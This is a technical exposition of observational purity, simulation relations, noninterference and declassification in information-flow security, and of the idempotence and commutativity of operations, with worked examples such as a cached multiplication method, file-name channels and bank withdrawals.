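The code of `memoProd` is the same as before, and it still changes no field that outside code can read. The two statements are therefore equivalent on their own but not inside a larger program. This means ≈_out is not a congruence, so a programmer can't rely on it when switching checks off. The relation accounts for the fields an observer can read directly, but not for the methods the observer can call to learn more.

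Leaks can be harder to spot than this one. Barnett and colleagues describe a method that throws an exception if the cache already holds the answer for its argument, and otherwise computes and returns the answer. Every value it returns is correct, but a caller can tell from the exception that the method has already been called with that argument. They also warn that private fields don't protect a cache if some method returns a pointer to the table that holds it, because outside code can then read the table directly.

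### Hidden caches that disagree

Even without `leak()`, ≈_out is not a congruence. Two states can both have `f` equal to 3 and `arg` equal to 4, but have `farg` equal to 12 in the first and 99 in the second. They look the same from outside D, yet `d.memoProd(4)` returns 12 in the first and 99 in the second. By this definition, then, `memoProd` is not equivalent even to itself.

A program that contains no check can therefore fail the comparison. Although `skip` ≈_out `skip` is true, putting `skip` after the line `y = d.memoProd(4).val` gives a program that is not equivalent to itself, because it can start from two states that look alike and end with different values in `y`.

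No run reaches the state with 99, since no method of D stores a wrong product. The problem is that ≈_out covers states that can't occur. Requiring all hidden fields to be equal would be too strict, because the states before and after `memoProd(4)` would then count as different, and the cache would be a visible effect again. The right relation has to ignore whether the cache is full but still require any cached product to be correct.

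### A relation that includes the invariant

A simulation relation meets this need. It relates states that look alike from outside, and every operation of the module preserves it. For class D, Naumann uses a relation R such that *s* R *t* if

- *s* and *t* look alike from outside D,
- each D object has the same `f` in both states, and
- each D object satisfies the cache invariant in both states.

The fields `arg` and `farg` may differ. To show that a method preserves R, we run it from two related states with the same argument and check that it gives the same answer and ends in related states.

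- `get()` returns `f`, which is the same in both states, and changes nothing.
- `set(v)` puts the same number into `f` in both states and sets `arg` to 0, so the invariant holds.
- `memoProd(0)` returns 0 in both states. For any other `n`, `memoProd(n)` either multiplies, or finds that `arg` equals `n` and returns `farg`, which is `f` × `n` by the invariant. It therefore returns `f` × `n` in both states, even if only one of them has the answer in its cache. If it writes to the cache, it stores a correct product.
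- `leak()` can return 0 from one state and 4 from the other, so it does not preserve R.

The state in which `farg` is 99 violates the invariant, so R relates it to no state at all.

Outside code must also preserve R. This follows from the checks on D's own methods if outside code can't get references to hidden objects. Banerjee and Naumann proved a theorem of this kind for a Java-like language. Such theorems fail in general when programs can share references to objects that change, so theirs requires programs to keep hidden objects confined to their owners. Naumann assumes such a theorem and builds on it.

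The approach also works for other hidden writes. Barnett and colleagues mention a class that stores a collection in an array with gaps, where some operations close the gaps as a side effect. A suitable R relates arrays that differ only in the position of their gaps.

No suitable R can be found for the invented `get_message` tool if it has a request quota. R would have to relate a state with 100 remaining requests to one with 99, because those are the states before and after a call. If reading preserves R, then after 99 more reads from each state, R also relates 1 remaining request to 0. The next read succeeds in one state and fails in the other, so R cannot meet all its requirements.

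Barnett and colleagues point out that when a relation ignores only the hidden fields, saying that the methods of the class preserve it is the same as saying that they satisfy the security property of noninterference. Security researchers prove noninterference through similar step-by-step conditions, called unwinding conditions.

### The main theorem

Naumann's main theorem compares a condition with a weakly pure counterpart. For `memoProd`, the counterpart is a method `pureProd`, which multiplies every time and keeps no cache. Let Q be a condition that calls `memoProd`, and let N be the same condition with `pureProd` instead. Suppose that R is a simulation relation for D, and that

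1. from related states, Q and N give the same answer and end in related states;
2. N is weakly pure; and
3. N finishes whenever Q does.

Then, for every context C outside D and a properly initialized program,

C[`assert Q`] ≈_out C[`skip`].

The proof replaces Q with N and then removes N. Every context preserves R, and states related by R look the same from outside, so C[`assert Q`] and C[`assert N`] are equivalent to an outside observer. Since N is weakly pure, `skip` can then replace `assert N`, as shown earlier.

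Condition 3 is necessary because the equivalence ignores runs that don't finish. An N that loops forever never changes an object, so it counts as weakly pure. It would also satisfy condition 1 for any Q, including one that visibly overwrites the caller's data.

Barnett and colleagues give a version that needs no counterpart. In theirs, Q is observationally pure outside D if there is a simulation relation R such that

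if Q takes *s* to *s*′, then *s*′ R *s*.

For `memoProd(4)` with `f` = 3, the cache is empty in *s* and contains 4 and 12 in *s*′. R relates the two states because `f` has the same value in both and the invariant holds in both. This version also requires R to be transitive, meaning that if *s* R *t* and *t* R *u*, then *s* R *u*.

Both versions apply only to code outside D. A method inside D could call `memoProd(4)` in an assertion and then return `arg`, so switching off the assertion could change the method's result.

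### What the theory assumes away

In both papers, the observer is still the code that calls the method. This code can't measure time or power consumption or do arithmetic on addresses, and it never runs out of memory.

These assumptions can fail in practice. A caller that measures time may detect that a cached answer arrives faster. A weakly pure check that creates many objects may use up the memory and crash a program that would otherwise have finished. In C, a program can inspect addresses and so detect that an extra object has shifted the addresses of later objects. Even in Java, as Cok and Leavens point out, the state of the heap can affect an object's hash code, a number that some collections use to find objects quickly. Running a weakly pure check can therefore change later hash codes. Code that relies only on equal objects having equal hash codes won't be affected, but a program that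 prints a hash code might produce different output.

Barnett and colleagues also limit their theory to single-threaded programs. Naumann conjectured that the extension to concurrency would be straightforward, but `memoProd` above would need a lock because the invariant is false between the two assignments. This does no harm with a single thread. But suppose one thread calls `memoProd(4)` on the initial object, sets `arg` to 4, and pauses before it stores the product. A second thread that calls `memoProd(4)` then finds `arg` equal to 4 and returns the old `farg`, which is 0 instead of 12.

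The choice of observer also explains why Barnett and colleagues count a method as observationally pure even if it writes to a log file, as long as the rest of the program never reads the log. Deleting the call would change no later result in the program. An administrator who reads the log would notice a missing line, but the administrator isn't part of the program. The theory also allows a different choice, since its model of memory can represent output as an object. If the log is an object that outside code can see, the same method isn't observationally pure.

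### "No visible effect" and "same answer" are different properties

*Checking Observational Purity of Procedures* (Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam, 2019) instead defines a procedure as observationally pure if it always returns the same value for the same argument, whatever calls came before. Its main example, `factCache`, computes factorials and stores its latest argument and result in the private variables `lastN` and `g`. `factCache(5)` returns 120 whether or not the result is already cached.

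Arora and colleagues say that their notion of observational purity is the same as those of Barnett and colleagues and Naumann. But having no effect and giving the same answer are independent properties, as we saw earlier with the time tool and `get_message`, and this is also true for methods with hidden state.

The method `get()` in class D writes nothing, so it is weakly pure and therefore has no visible effect. But on the same object it returns 3 before `set(5)` and 5 afterwards. `memoProd(4)` likewise returns 12 at first and 20 later.

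The hidden write to `lastN` in `factCache` would become a visible effect if the factorial library also had a procedure `last()` that returned `lastN`. `factCache` would still give the same answer for the same argument. But `lastN` starts at 0, so a program that called only `last()` would get 0, while one that called `factCache(5)` first would get 5.

| Method | No visible effect | Same argument, same answer |
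|---|---|---|
| `get`, in a class with `set` | yes | no |
| `factCache`, in a library with `last` | no | yes |
| `factCache`, alone in its library | yes | yes |

Arora and colleagues present their theory in a simplified setting, a library with a single procedure. There, the two properties are equivalent if the procedure is deterministic and every call finishes. If each answer depends only on the argument, deleting a call can't change any later answer. Conversely, if deleting a call never changes a later answer, we can delete all the calls before a given one without changing its answer. That answer must then be the one the procedure would have given at the start, which depends only on the argument. The properties need not be equivalent once the library has other procedures, because these may change what the first procedure reads or reveal what it writes.

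The difference matters when we remove calls from a program. We can delete a call that has no visible effect if nothing uses its result. If a procedure always gives the same answer for the same argument, we can save the answer and skip later calls with that argument, but only if nothing depends on their effects. If a program calls `factCache(5)`, `factCache(6)`, `factCache(5)` and `last()` in that order, `last()` returns 5. If a compiler replaces the third call with the saved answer 120, `last()` returns 6. Arora and colleagues suggest this kind of reuse as an application, and it is safe as long as no other procedure reveals the private variables.

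Cok and Leavens noticed a related gap in Naumann's definitions, which don't explicitly require a method's result to be independent of hidden state. The method `leak()` writes nothing, so it counts as pure even though it returns the contents of the cache. A simulation relation that allows the cache to differ rules out `leak()` indirectly, but Cok and Leavens wanted to state the requirement explicitly. The requirement is weaker than demanding the same answer every time, because a method may return a field like `f` if the designer doesn't class that field as hidden.

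Some tools for Java name the two properties separately. In the Checker Framework's *SideEffectFree* documentation, `Pure` means both together, as in common usage. OpenJML's *Pure methods* lists four kinds of purity, all of which forbid changes to existing state, so `memoProd` would satisfy none of them. A `spec_pure` method may read the current state, as `get()` does, while a `no_state` method must not depend on the heap. In *A Logical Analysis of Framing for Specifications with Pure Method Calls*, Banerjee, Naumann and Nikouei want the specification of a pure method to include its read effects, the parts of the state it reads. Someone who knows that `get()` reads only `f` can reuse its result until something writes to `f`.

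### Does every such method have a weakly pure counterpart?

To use the main theorem to prove that a method is observationally pure, someone has to find a weakly pure counterpart and a simulation relation. Naumann left open whether these always exist. If they don't, failing to find them may not indicate whether the method has a visible effect.

The obvious candidate for the counterpart runs the method, keeps its answer, and restores every pre-existing object to its previous state. Naumann notes that this behavior is easy to define mathematically, but two difficulties remain. All the other methods of the class must preserve the relation between the method and its counterpart, and it must be possible to write the counterpart as a program in the language.

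The answer depends on what "observationally pure" means. If it means only that a method changes no field that outside code can read, the answer is no, and a class with `leak()` is a counterexample. `memoProd` still meets the definition there, but after `memoProd(4)` the field `arg` is 4, while a weakly pure counterpart that starts from an empty cache leaves it at 0. `leak()` then returns different numbers, so no simulation relation can connect the two methods. The question is harder for methods whose writes no outside context can detect.

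That question appears to be open. The abstract of *Observational purity and encapsulation* gives only the direction already proved, that a method is observationally pure if it simulates a weakly pure one. Barnett and colleagues avoid the problem by making the existence of a simulation relation part of their definition, and neither Cok and Leavens nor Arora and colleagues address it. Complete proof methods, such as Sumii's, exist for observational equivalence in other languages with changeable memory, but they start from two given programs, and here one of the two may not exist.

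## What does noninterference require?

Computer security has its own version of the deletion test, which checks whether one user of a shared machine can affect what another user sees. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called the absence of any such effect noninterference.

They model the machine as a set of states with a fixed starting state. Users issue commands. One function gives the next state when a given user issues a given command, and another gives what each user sees in a given state, such as the contents of a screen. A history α is a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it. Let run(α) be the state the machine reaches after α, and let purge(α, u) be α without the commands of user u. Then u does not interfere with v if, for every history α,

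output(run(α), v) = output(run(purge(α, u)), v).

The definition is one-way, so v's commands may still affect what u sees. If nobody else can see any effect of a user's commands, Goguen and Meseguer call that user invisible. A military system with levels of secrecy is secure in their sense if, for every level, the users at that level and above are invisible to everyone below. The model leaves out anything users learn outside the system, such as by talking to each other.

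### A four-step history

*Policies and Channels*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas, gives a short history in which purging makes a difference. User H may see secrets, but user L may not. No file called F0 exists at the start.

1. H creates F0.
2. L creates F0.
3. L writes 37 to F0.
4. L reads F0.

Suppose all users share one set of file names, creating a file whose name is already taken does nothing, L can't write to H's files, and a forbidden read shows 0. Then L sees 0 at the end. Without H's command, L creates the file and sees 37, so H interferes with L.

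If each user has a separate set of names, H's F0 and L's F0 are different files, and L sees 37 with or without H's command.

| Step | Shared names | Shared names, H purged | Separate names | Separate names, H purged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H creates F0 | H owns F0 | – | H has an F0 | – |
| L creates F0 | no change | L owns F0 | L has an F0 too | L has an F0 |
| L writes 37 | refused | F0 holds 37 | L's F0 holds 37 | L's F0 holds 37 |
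| L reads F0 | **0** | **37** | **37** | **37** |

In the first system, the file permissions work as intended, since L never reads anything that H wrote. L still gets information from H by learning whether a file name is taken. If H and L agree on a code beforehand, H can send L one bit by creating the file or not, and they can delete the file and repeat this as often as they like.

### Purging a tool call

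To apply the definition to a tool, let u be the tool and v the observer. Goguen and Meseguer also define a purge that removes chosen commands regardless of who issued them. This fits even better, because we can remove every call to `get_message` and leave the rest of the history unchanged.

The deletion test, which removes one call, is equivalent to the purge requirement, which removes all of them. If removing a single call never changes what v sees, we can remove the calls one at a time until none is left. Conversely, suppose purging never changes what v sees. The history *h*, *c*, *k* and the shorter history *h*, *k* become identical once we purge the tool's calls. After each of them, v sees what it would see after that purged history, so v sees the same after both. The formula compares only the final outputs, but it has to hold for every history, including every shorter one, so v can't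 notice a difference along the way.

*Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) models every output as the response to a particular action. The return value of a tool call therefore belongs to that call and is removed when the call is deleted, while v's view consists of the responses to v's own actions. This excludes the return value from v's view, as the deletion test does explicitly.

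### Checking one step at a time

The four-step history proves that the system with shared names fails, but it doesn't prove that the system with separate names is secure, because the definition covers every history. Unwinding conditions replace this requirement with conditions on single steps. Rushby's version starts with a relation between states for each observer v, written *s* ~ᵥ *t*, which is meant to hold when *s* and *t* look the same to v. It must be an equivalence relation, and it must satisfy three conditions:

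- **Output consistency:** if *s* ~ᵥ *t*, then v gets the same output in *s* and *t*.
- **Step consistency:** if *s* ~ᵥ *t*, then step(*s*, *a*) ~ᵥ step(*t*, *a*) for every action *a*.
- **Local respect:** if *a* belongs to a user who must not interfere with v, then *s* ~ᵥ step(*s*, *a*).

Here step(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows *s* when someone performs *a*. The proof that these conditions are sufficient compares the full history with the purged history, starting both from the same state. When an action occurs in both, step consistency keeps the two states related. When an action occurs only in the full history, local respect relates the new state to the old one, which was already related to the current state in the purged history. The final states are therefore related, so *v* sees the same output in both by output consistency.

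For the system with separate names, we can relate two states if L's files and L's screen are the same in both. H's commands change neither, so local respect holds. L's commands read nothing else, so step consistency holds too. Output consistency follows directly because related states have the same L screen.

When names are shared, no relation satisfies all three conditions. Local respect would relate the state without F0 to the state in which H owns F0. Step consistency would keep the two states related through L's three commands. After those commands, one screen shows 37 and the other shows 0, which violates output consistency.

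The conditions closely match the proof that `memoProd`, the multiplication method with a hidden cache, is observationally pure. The method corresponds to u, and code outside the class corresponds to v.

| Unwinding condition | What it means for `memoProd` |
|---|---|
| Output consistency | States related by R look alike from outside the class |
| Step consistency | Every method of the class preserves R |
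| Local respect | `memoProd` ends in a state related to the one it started from |

Local respect is the only condition specifically about the operation we want to delete. The other conditions apply to every operation that might run afterwards, so adding `leak()` to the class exposes the cache even though `memoProd` still satisfies local respect.

Rushby also proved a converse, that every machine of this kind that satisfies noninterference has a suitable relation. It relates two reachable states if running the same sequence of actions from both, followed by any action of v, always gives v the same response. These sequences correspond to the contexts in observational equivalence. Although the relation exists, someone still has to describe it simply enough to check it.

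### Secret inputs instead of secret actions

Many programs receive their secrets as values, not as a sequence of commands. We can replace one secret value with another, but it's often unclear what deleting it would mean. The definition for programs therefore compares two runs with different secrets.

The earlier definition already implies a comparison of this kind. If two histories differ only in u's commands, they have the same purged version, so v sees the same after both. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, give the corresponding condition for a program C:

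if *s*₁ =_L *s*₂, then C(*s*₁) ≈_L C(*s*₂).

Here *s*₁ =_L *s*₂ means the two starting states have the same public values, and ≈_L means the observer can't tell the two results apart. In the simplest case, two runs with the same public inputs must produce the same public outputs.

A program can violate this without ever copying a secret. Let `h` be secret and `l` public:

```
l := 0;
if h is odd then l := 1
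```

If `h` is 3, the program ends with `l` equal to 1. If `h` is 2, the second assignment never runs, but the observer still learns from the 0 that `h` is even. Detecting this leak requires comparing the run with what would have happened for another value of `h`. Noninterference is therefore a hyperproperty, a property of sets of runs, which affects how people can test for it.

Deletion returns in an equation that Sabelfeld and Myers attribute to Leino and Joshi. Let `havoc` be a command that sets `h` to an arbitrary value. Then C is secure if

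`havoc; C; havoc` = `C; havoc`.

The last `havoc` scrambles the final value of `h` on both sides, so the equation compares only public results. The first `havoc` appears only on the left, so the equation holds only if changing the secret before C runs has no side effect, in the deletion test's sense, for someone who sees only C's public results.

Noninterference can also protect data from corruption. If we replace "secret" with "untrusted" and "public" with "trusted", the condition requires that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted data. Sabelfeld and Myers point out that this covers only part of integrity, because a program can also damage its data by computing the wrong answer without any outside influence.

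Noninterference protects secret inputs, but not secrets that the system itself produces. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* gives the example of a system that turns a public number into a secret cryptographic key. If the system also sends the key over a public channel, it still satisfies noninterference, because the secret user supplied no inputs and so there is nothing to purge.

Comparing histories has an advantage over looking for correlations. McLean describes a system that copies every public change into a secret audit file before it makes the change. The audit file then predicts the public file, so a simple test for statistical dependence reports a flow from secret to public. But a public user wrote the value in the public file, and the audit file did not influence it. McLean concludes that a breach requires a causal dependency as well as a statistical one.

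### Observers who notice more, or less

The relation ≈_L defines what the observer can distinguish, so changing it can change whether a program counts as secure. For example, `while h = 1 do skip` loops forever if `h` is 1 and otherwise stops at once. It changes no public variable, so it is secure if ≈_L compares only runs that finish, as Naumann's definition of purity does. It is insecure if the observer can tell whether it has stopped, because that reveals whether `h` is 1.

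In practice nobody can distinguish a program that never stops from a very slow one, so Sabelfeld and Myers treat this leak as a special case of a timing leak. One remedy for timing leaks is to pad the branches of a conditional with dummy commands until they take the same number of steps. The cache can defeat this remedy. In the following program every variable is secret:

```
if h = 1 then x := a else x := b;
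x := a
```

Both branches take one step, so an observer who only counts steps can't learn the secret `h`. But if `h` is 1, the program has already fetched `a` when it reaches the last line, so it's likely to finish sooner, and an observer with an accurate clock could learn the secret from that difference.

An observer who can run a program many times may learn from frequencies. Suppose a program sets `l` to a secret four-digit PIN with probability 1/10 and otherwise to a random number from 0 to 9999. Every number is a possible result whatever the PIN is, so comparing the sets of possible results reveals no leak. However, the correct PIN appears with probability

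0.1 + 0.9/10,000 = 0.10009,

and every other number appears with probability 0.00009. A few dozen runs will usually be enough to identify the PIN.

Researchers sometimes choose a weaker observer because their methods can't provide security against a stronger one. Rushby (1982), in *Proof of Separability*, wanted to prove that the users of a shared computer are isolated from each other. His first definition required each user's sequence of outputs to depend only on that user's own inputs. A computer that serves its users in turn does not meet this definition, because one user's activity affects how long another waits. Rushby therefore ignored repetitions, so that 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 counts as 1, 2, 3. He also allowed one sequence to stop early, since one user might crash the machine for everyone. He stated that both problems are security flaws his technique could not exclude. A system can therefore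 meet the final definition and still let one user signal to another through delays.

An observer may also see results imprecisely. Giacobazzi and Mastroeni (2004), in *Abstract Non-Interference*, define noninterference relative to the properties of the data that an attacker can determine, such as whether a number is positive or negative. Take the program

`l := l × (h² + 1)`

with `l` equal to 3 at the start. The result is 3 if `h` is 0, 6 if `h` is 1 and 15 if `h` is 2, so someone who sees the exact number learns something about `h`. Someone who sees only its sign learns nothing, because `h² + 1` is always positive. But someone who sees only whether the result is odd or even learns whether `h` is. The sign and the parity are both partial views, and security against one doesn't imply security against the other.

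Giacobazzi and Mastroeni also developed methods for working out the most precise attackers who still can't violate the security of a given program. A simple case is

`l := l + 2h`,

where `h` may be any whole number. If `l` starts out odd, the result can be any odd number, depending on `h`, and if `l` starts out even, it can be any even number. An observer who could tell two odd results apart would learn something about `h`, and the same is true of two even results. The most that an observer can see without learning anything is therefore the parity. This tells a user of the program more than a verdict of "secure" or "insecure" would, because it identifies the strongest observer for whom the program is secure.

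### When the same history can end in different ways

Goguen and Meseguer's formula assumes that a history determines what v sees. If the system makes random choices or runs several threads at once, two runs of the same history can give v different outputs, so v's outputs may differ between the full and the purged history even if u has no effect on them.

An obvious repair is to compare the sets of possible outputs. McLean describes one such definition, McCullough's generalized noninterference. It requires that if secret inputs are added to or deleted from any possible run, there is another possible run that has the altered inputs and otherwise differs from the first only, if at all, in its secret outputs. For deletion, this means that v's view of a run with the operation must also be a possible view without it.

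The definition is weak. It accepts the PIN program, since every number remains possible. A design that satisfies it can also stop satisfying it after refinement, when a programmer or a machine settles choices that the design left open. Suppose a design allows a program to publish either 0 or 1. The design reveals nothing about a secret bit, because both results are always possible. An implementation that always publishes the secret bit follows the design but reveals the secret.

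A scheduler, the part of a system that decides which thread runs next, can cause such a leak by accident. Sabelfeld and Myers discuss an example with two threads, in which `slow` is a long series of steps that do nothing:

```
Thread 1:  if h = 1 then slow;  l := 1
Thread 2:  l := 0
```

If the threads can take turns in any order, `l` can end as 0 or 1 whatever the value of `h`. But if `h` is 0 or 1 and the scheduler gives each thread a fixed amount of time, starting with thread 1, the final value of `l` is `h`. If `h` is 0, thread 1 finishes in its first turn, and thread 2 then sets `l` to 0. If `h` is 1, thread 1 runs out of time during `slow`, thread 2 sets `l` to 0, and thread 1 later sets it to 1.

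One remedy, which Sabelfeld and Myers trace to Roscoe, is to require that the public results have the same single value whatever the secret inputs are. Then no later choice can introduce a leak, because none can affect the public results. But the condition also rules out harmless randomness, such as a public dice roll.

A separate problem is that two systems may each satisfy generalized noninterference but violate it when connected. McLean reports that McCullough rejected it for this reason in favour of a stronger property, restrictiveness. In the following example of such a failure, *x* ⊕ *y* is 0 if the bits *x* and *y* are equal and 1 if they differ, and a missing input counts as 0.

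- Component A receives a secret bit *h*. It picks a secret bit *r* at random and sends it out, receives a secret bit *s*, and publishes *p* = *h* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *s*.
- Component B receives *r* as a secret input. It picks a secret bit *s* at random, sends it out, and publishes *q* = *r* ⊕ *s*.

Each component satisfies generalized noninterference on its own. If we change one of A's secret inputs, a different choice of *r* gives the same *p*. If we change B's secret input, a different choice of *s* gives the same *q*. When we connect them, so that A sends *r* to B and B sends *s* to A, an observer who sees both published bits can compute

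*p* ⊕ *q* = *h* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *s* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *s* = *h*.

A was secure because *r* could have been different without any visible change. Once B receives *r*, a different *r* changes *q* unless *s* also changes, and changing *s* changes *p*. The property is not preserved in a larger system, much as an equivalence that isn't a congruence may fail inside a larger program.

### Systems that have to reveal something

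A common objection to noninterference is that few useful systems satisfy it. Strict noninterference forbids a login screen from rejecting a wrong guess, because the rejection reveals something about the password. It also forbids encrypted messages, because they depend on the secret text, even if nobody without the key can read it.

Goguen and Meseguer allowed for exceptions with conditional noninterference, which purges a command only if some condition holds at that point in the history. They used it to require that a command have no effect if the user lacks permission for it. Suppose a user tries a command without permission, a second user grants the permission, and the first user tries again. The purge removes the first attempt and keeps the second. Whether a system meets this requirement depends on the observer. If it logs refused attempts, it violates the requirement for anyone who can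 read the log.

Other systems need to let information through, but only by a particular route. Rushby's main example is a device that encrypts messages before sending them over a network. Plain text enters on one side, and everything except addresses must pass through the encryption unit before leaving on the other. Addresses take a separate bypass. The policy is intransitive because the input side may affect the encryption unit, and the encryption unit may affect the output side, but the input side must not affect the output side directly.

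The ordinary purge can't express this, as a smaller example shows. H may affect a downgrader D, a trusted party that decides what to release, and D may affect L. Consider this history:

1. H writes 5 in a secret file.
2. D releases the file's contents to L.
3. H writes 8 in the file.
4. L reads what D released.

L sees 5, as intended. Purging H's commands would leave D with nothing to release, so L would see something else and the system fails the test. Rushby uses Haigh and Young's definition, which purges only actions that have no permitted route to the observer through later actions. Here it keeps the first write, because D acts after it, and removes the second. L sees 5 with or without the second write, so the system passes on this history. If L saw 8, removing the second write would change what L sees and expose the leak.

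The unwinding conditions need a corresponding change. Two states that differ only in the secret file look the same to L, but after D releases the file they no longer do, so step consistency fails. Rushby's weaker condition requires two states that look the same to L to still look the same to L after an action only if they also looked the same to whoever performed it. D can see the file, so the condition doesn't apply to these two states. Rushby used a verification system to check the proof that the new conditions are sufficient. He also showed that for transitive policies, where every permitted chain of influence is also permitted directly, the new definition agrees with the ordinary one.

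An intransitive policy restricts the route information can take, but not what information passes along it. A system that copies H's whole file to L whenever D takes any action would satisfy the definition, because D has then acted after H's writes. Rushby notes that specifying what the components on the permitted route must do is a separate problem.

Declassification policies address the content by stating which secret information a program may release. This differs from choosing a weaker observer, as Mastroeni (2013), in *Abstract interpretation-based approaches to Security*, explains: one approach limits what the attacker can see, and the other allows some of the secret to flow. For a login screen, the policy might allow the program to reveal whether the guess is correct. The requirement then becomes:

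if two runs agree on public inputs and on whether the guess is correct, they agree on public outputs.

Suppose the guess is 1111. The guess is wrong whether the password is 1234 or 5678, so the program must respond the same way in both cases. A program that only answers "wrong" meets this requirement. A program that also says when the first digit is right does not, because it would say so for 1234 but not for 5678.

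This still doesn't limit how much an attacker can learn from repeated attempts. Someone allowed 10,000 guesses can find any four-digit password, and every answer they receive is permitted. Sabelfeld and Myers describe quantitative definitions that limit the amount of information leaked or the probability of a leak.

Zdancewic and Myers proposed robust declassification to deal with attackers who can influence what a program releases. It requires that an attacker who can change the system's behavior learn no more than one who only watches. Suppose a program publishes the average of a list of salaries. If an attacker can remove entries until only one person is left, the program publishes that person's salary. This violates robust declassification, even though the program still releases only the average.

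## What do idempotence and commutativity promise?

The definitions so far compare an operation with its absence. A payment fails that comparison for anyone who can see the account, as it should. Someone who calls a payment tool still needs to know what happens if the call runs twice by accident, or if two calls arrive in an unexpected order. Three laws cover deletion, repetition and reordering:

- *f* ≈ `skip`, so we can delete *f*;
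- *f*; *f* ≈ *f*, so we can repeat *f*;
- *f*; *g* ≈ *g*; *f*, so we can swap *f* and *g*.

An operation is idempotent if it satisfies the second law, and two operations commute if they satisfy the third. As before, ≈ means that the chosen observer sees no difference in any allowed context.

If nothing uses the results of the operations, the first law implies the other two. When *f* ≈ `skip`, we can replace *f* with `skip` anywhere, so *f*; *f* ≈ *f*, and both *f*; *g* and *g*; *f* are equivalent to *g*. The converse fails. Setting a counter to 5 is idempotent, but if the counter held 3, anyone who reads it afterwards can tell whether the operation ran.

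Results complicate this. Führmann, in *Varieties of Effects*, gives versions of the laws for expressions that may have effects and also return something. In simplified notation, they are:

| Property of M | Equivalent programs |
|---|---|
| Discardable | `x = M; return ()` and `return ()` |
| Copyable | `x = M; return (x, x)` and `x = M; y = M; return (x, y)` |
| Central | `x = M; y = N; return (x, y)` and `y = N; x = M; return (x, y)`, for every N |

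Copyability is stricter than idempotence, because two runs must also return the same result. Once results count, we can't always move an operation just because we can delete it. Reading a counter is discardable but not central, because the read can return a different value after a write.

### Six operations compared

The next table applies the versions with results to six simple operations. The counter starts at 3, and the observer sees the stored data and whatever the operations return. Only reading and drawing return anything.

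| Operation | Delete it if its result is unused? | Run it once instead of twice? | Swap it with another operation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the counter | yes | yes | with another read, yes; with "set to 5", no: it returns 3 before and 5 after |
| Set the counter to 5 | no: it stays at 3 | yes | with "set to 6", no: the later one wins |
| Increment the counter | no: it stays at 3 | no: it ends at 4, not 5 | with another increment, yes; with "set to 5", no: it ends at 5 or 6 |
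| Delete a file | no: the file remains | yes | with another delete, yes; with "create that file", no: the file exists only if creation comes last |
| Append a line to a log | no: the line is missing | no: there is one line, not two | with a different line, no: the lines change places |
| Draw a random number | yes | no: copying one draw always gives two equal numbers | yes |

Incrementing commutes with itself but isn't idempotent, while deleting a file is idempotent but doesn't commute with creating it. Trofimov and Novikov use a similar contrast to argue that we can't rank operations on a single scale from reversible to irreversible.

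The last row assumes independent draws and an observer who compares probabilities. *Effectful Mealy Machines* (2024) equates "copyable" with "deterministic", which explains why the draw fails the second test. *Effectful Semantics in 2-Dimensional Categories* (2023) notes that every computation is central in a language where probability is the effect. But a computer usually takes random numbers from a generator with stored state. An observer who knows that state can predict the next number, so for that observer, deleting a draw changes what comes later.

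Idempotent steps can also form a sequence that isn't idempotent. Suppose an agent replaces the contents of an archive with the contents of the inbox and then empties the inbox. Each step is idempotent, but repeating the whole sequence overwrites the archive with the contents of an empty inbox, so the messages are lost. Führmann proved the general point with functions on a set of at least three elements. An agent that restarts a failed plan from the beginning therefore needs the whole plan to be idempotent, which doesn't follow from each tool being labeled idempotent.

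### Rules based on reads and writes

A compiler can often establish the three laws by checking which parts of memory a computation may read and write. Benton, Kennedy and colleagues (2006), in *Reading, Writing and Relations*, proved such rules for a small language with a fixed set of memory cells, in which every program finishes. If reads(M) and writes(M) are the cells that M may read and write, then we can

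- delete M, if nothing uses its result and writes(M) is empty;
- replace two successive runs of M with one, if reads(M) and writes(M) have no cell in common;
- swap M and N, if neither needs the other's result, neither writes a cell that the other reads, and they write no cell in common.

The second rule works because the first run of M doesn't change any cell that M reads. The second run therefore reads the same values, returns the same result and writes the same values. The archive plan breaks this rule because it reads the inbox and later empties it.

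Benton and colleagues count only reads and writes that make a difference, so a cell that M overwrites and then restores isn't in writes(M). They checked the main results with the proof assistant Coq.

The rules are sufficient but not necessary. Two increments of the same cell commute, but the third rule doesn't allow a compiler to swap them because each one reads and writes that cell. Justifying the swap requires knowing that both operations add to the cell, not just which cells they use.

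In a richer language, where M can create new memory cells, the second rule needs an extra condition. Hofmann, in *Correctness of Effect-based Program Transformations*, requires that M's result contain no memory that M allocated. For example, if M returns a new empty list, two runs give two lists, and adding an item to one leaves the other empty. If we merge the runs, both names refer to the same list. For the same reason, we can't always merge two calls to a weakly pure method, which may create new objects.

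### A second delete

Whether an operation is idempotent can depend on what the observer sees. Suppose an agent deletes `report.txt` twice. Someone who sees only the files can't distinguish this from one deletion, but an administrator who reads the access log sees two entries. The agent may see "deleted" the first time and "not found" the second. The deletion is then idempotent with respect to the files but not copyable, because a copy of the first result can't stand in for the second.

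Whether log appends are idempotent or commute also depends on the observer. For an observer who reads the log from top to bottom, appending a line is not idempotent, and appends of different lines do not commute. If the observer sees only how often each line occurs, appends commute but still aren't idempotent. If the observer sees only whether each line occurs, appends are both idempotent and commutative. In Führmann's algebraic version, each expression adds an element *m* to a running record. An expression is copyable exactly when *m* combined with *m* is *m*, and two expressions commute exactly when their elements do. Choosing what the observer can see in the log amounts to choosing how the elements combine.

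### Two withdrawals from one account

Commutativity is a property of a pair of operations, and it can depend on the state in which they run. Suppose Alice and Bob share an account and each tries to withdraw 60. The bank refuses any withdrawal larger than the balance.

| Starting balance | Alice first | Bob first |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Alice gets 60, Bob gets nothing, 40 remains | Bob gets 60, Alice gets nothing, 40 remains |
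| 200 | both get 60, 80 remains | both get 60, 80 remains |

With 200 in the account, the order affects neither the answers nor the final balance. With 100, the order determines who gets the money, although someone who sees only the final balance would notice no difference. If Bob asked for 50 instead, the final balance would be 40 if Alice came first and 50 if Bob did.

Two withdrawals of 60 therefore commute when the balance is at least 120, because both succeed, and when it is below 60, because both fail. In between, they don't commute for anyone who sees the answers. A program that relies on this has to ensure the balance stays in the right range until both withdrawals have run, because a third withdrawal could reduce it from 200 to 100 after the program has checked.

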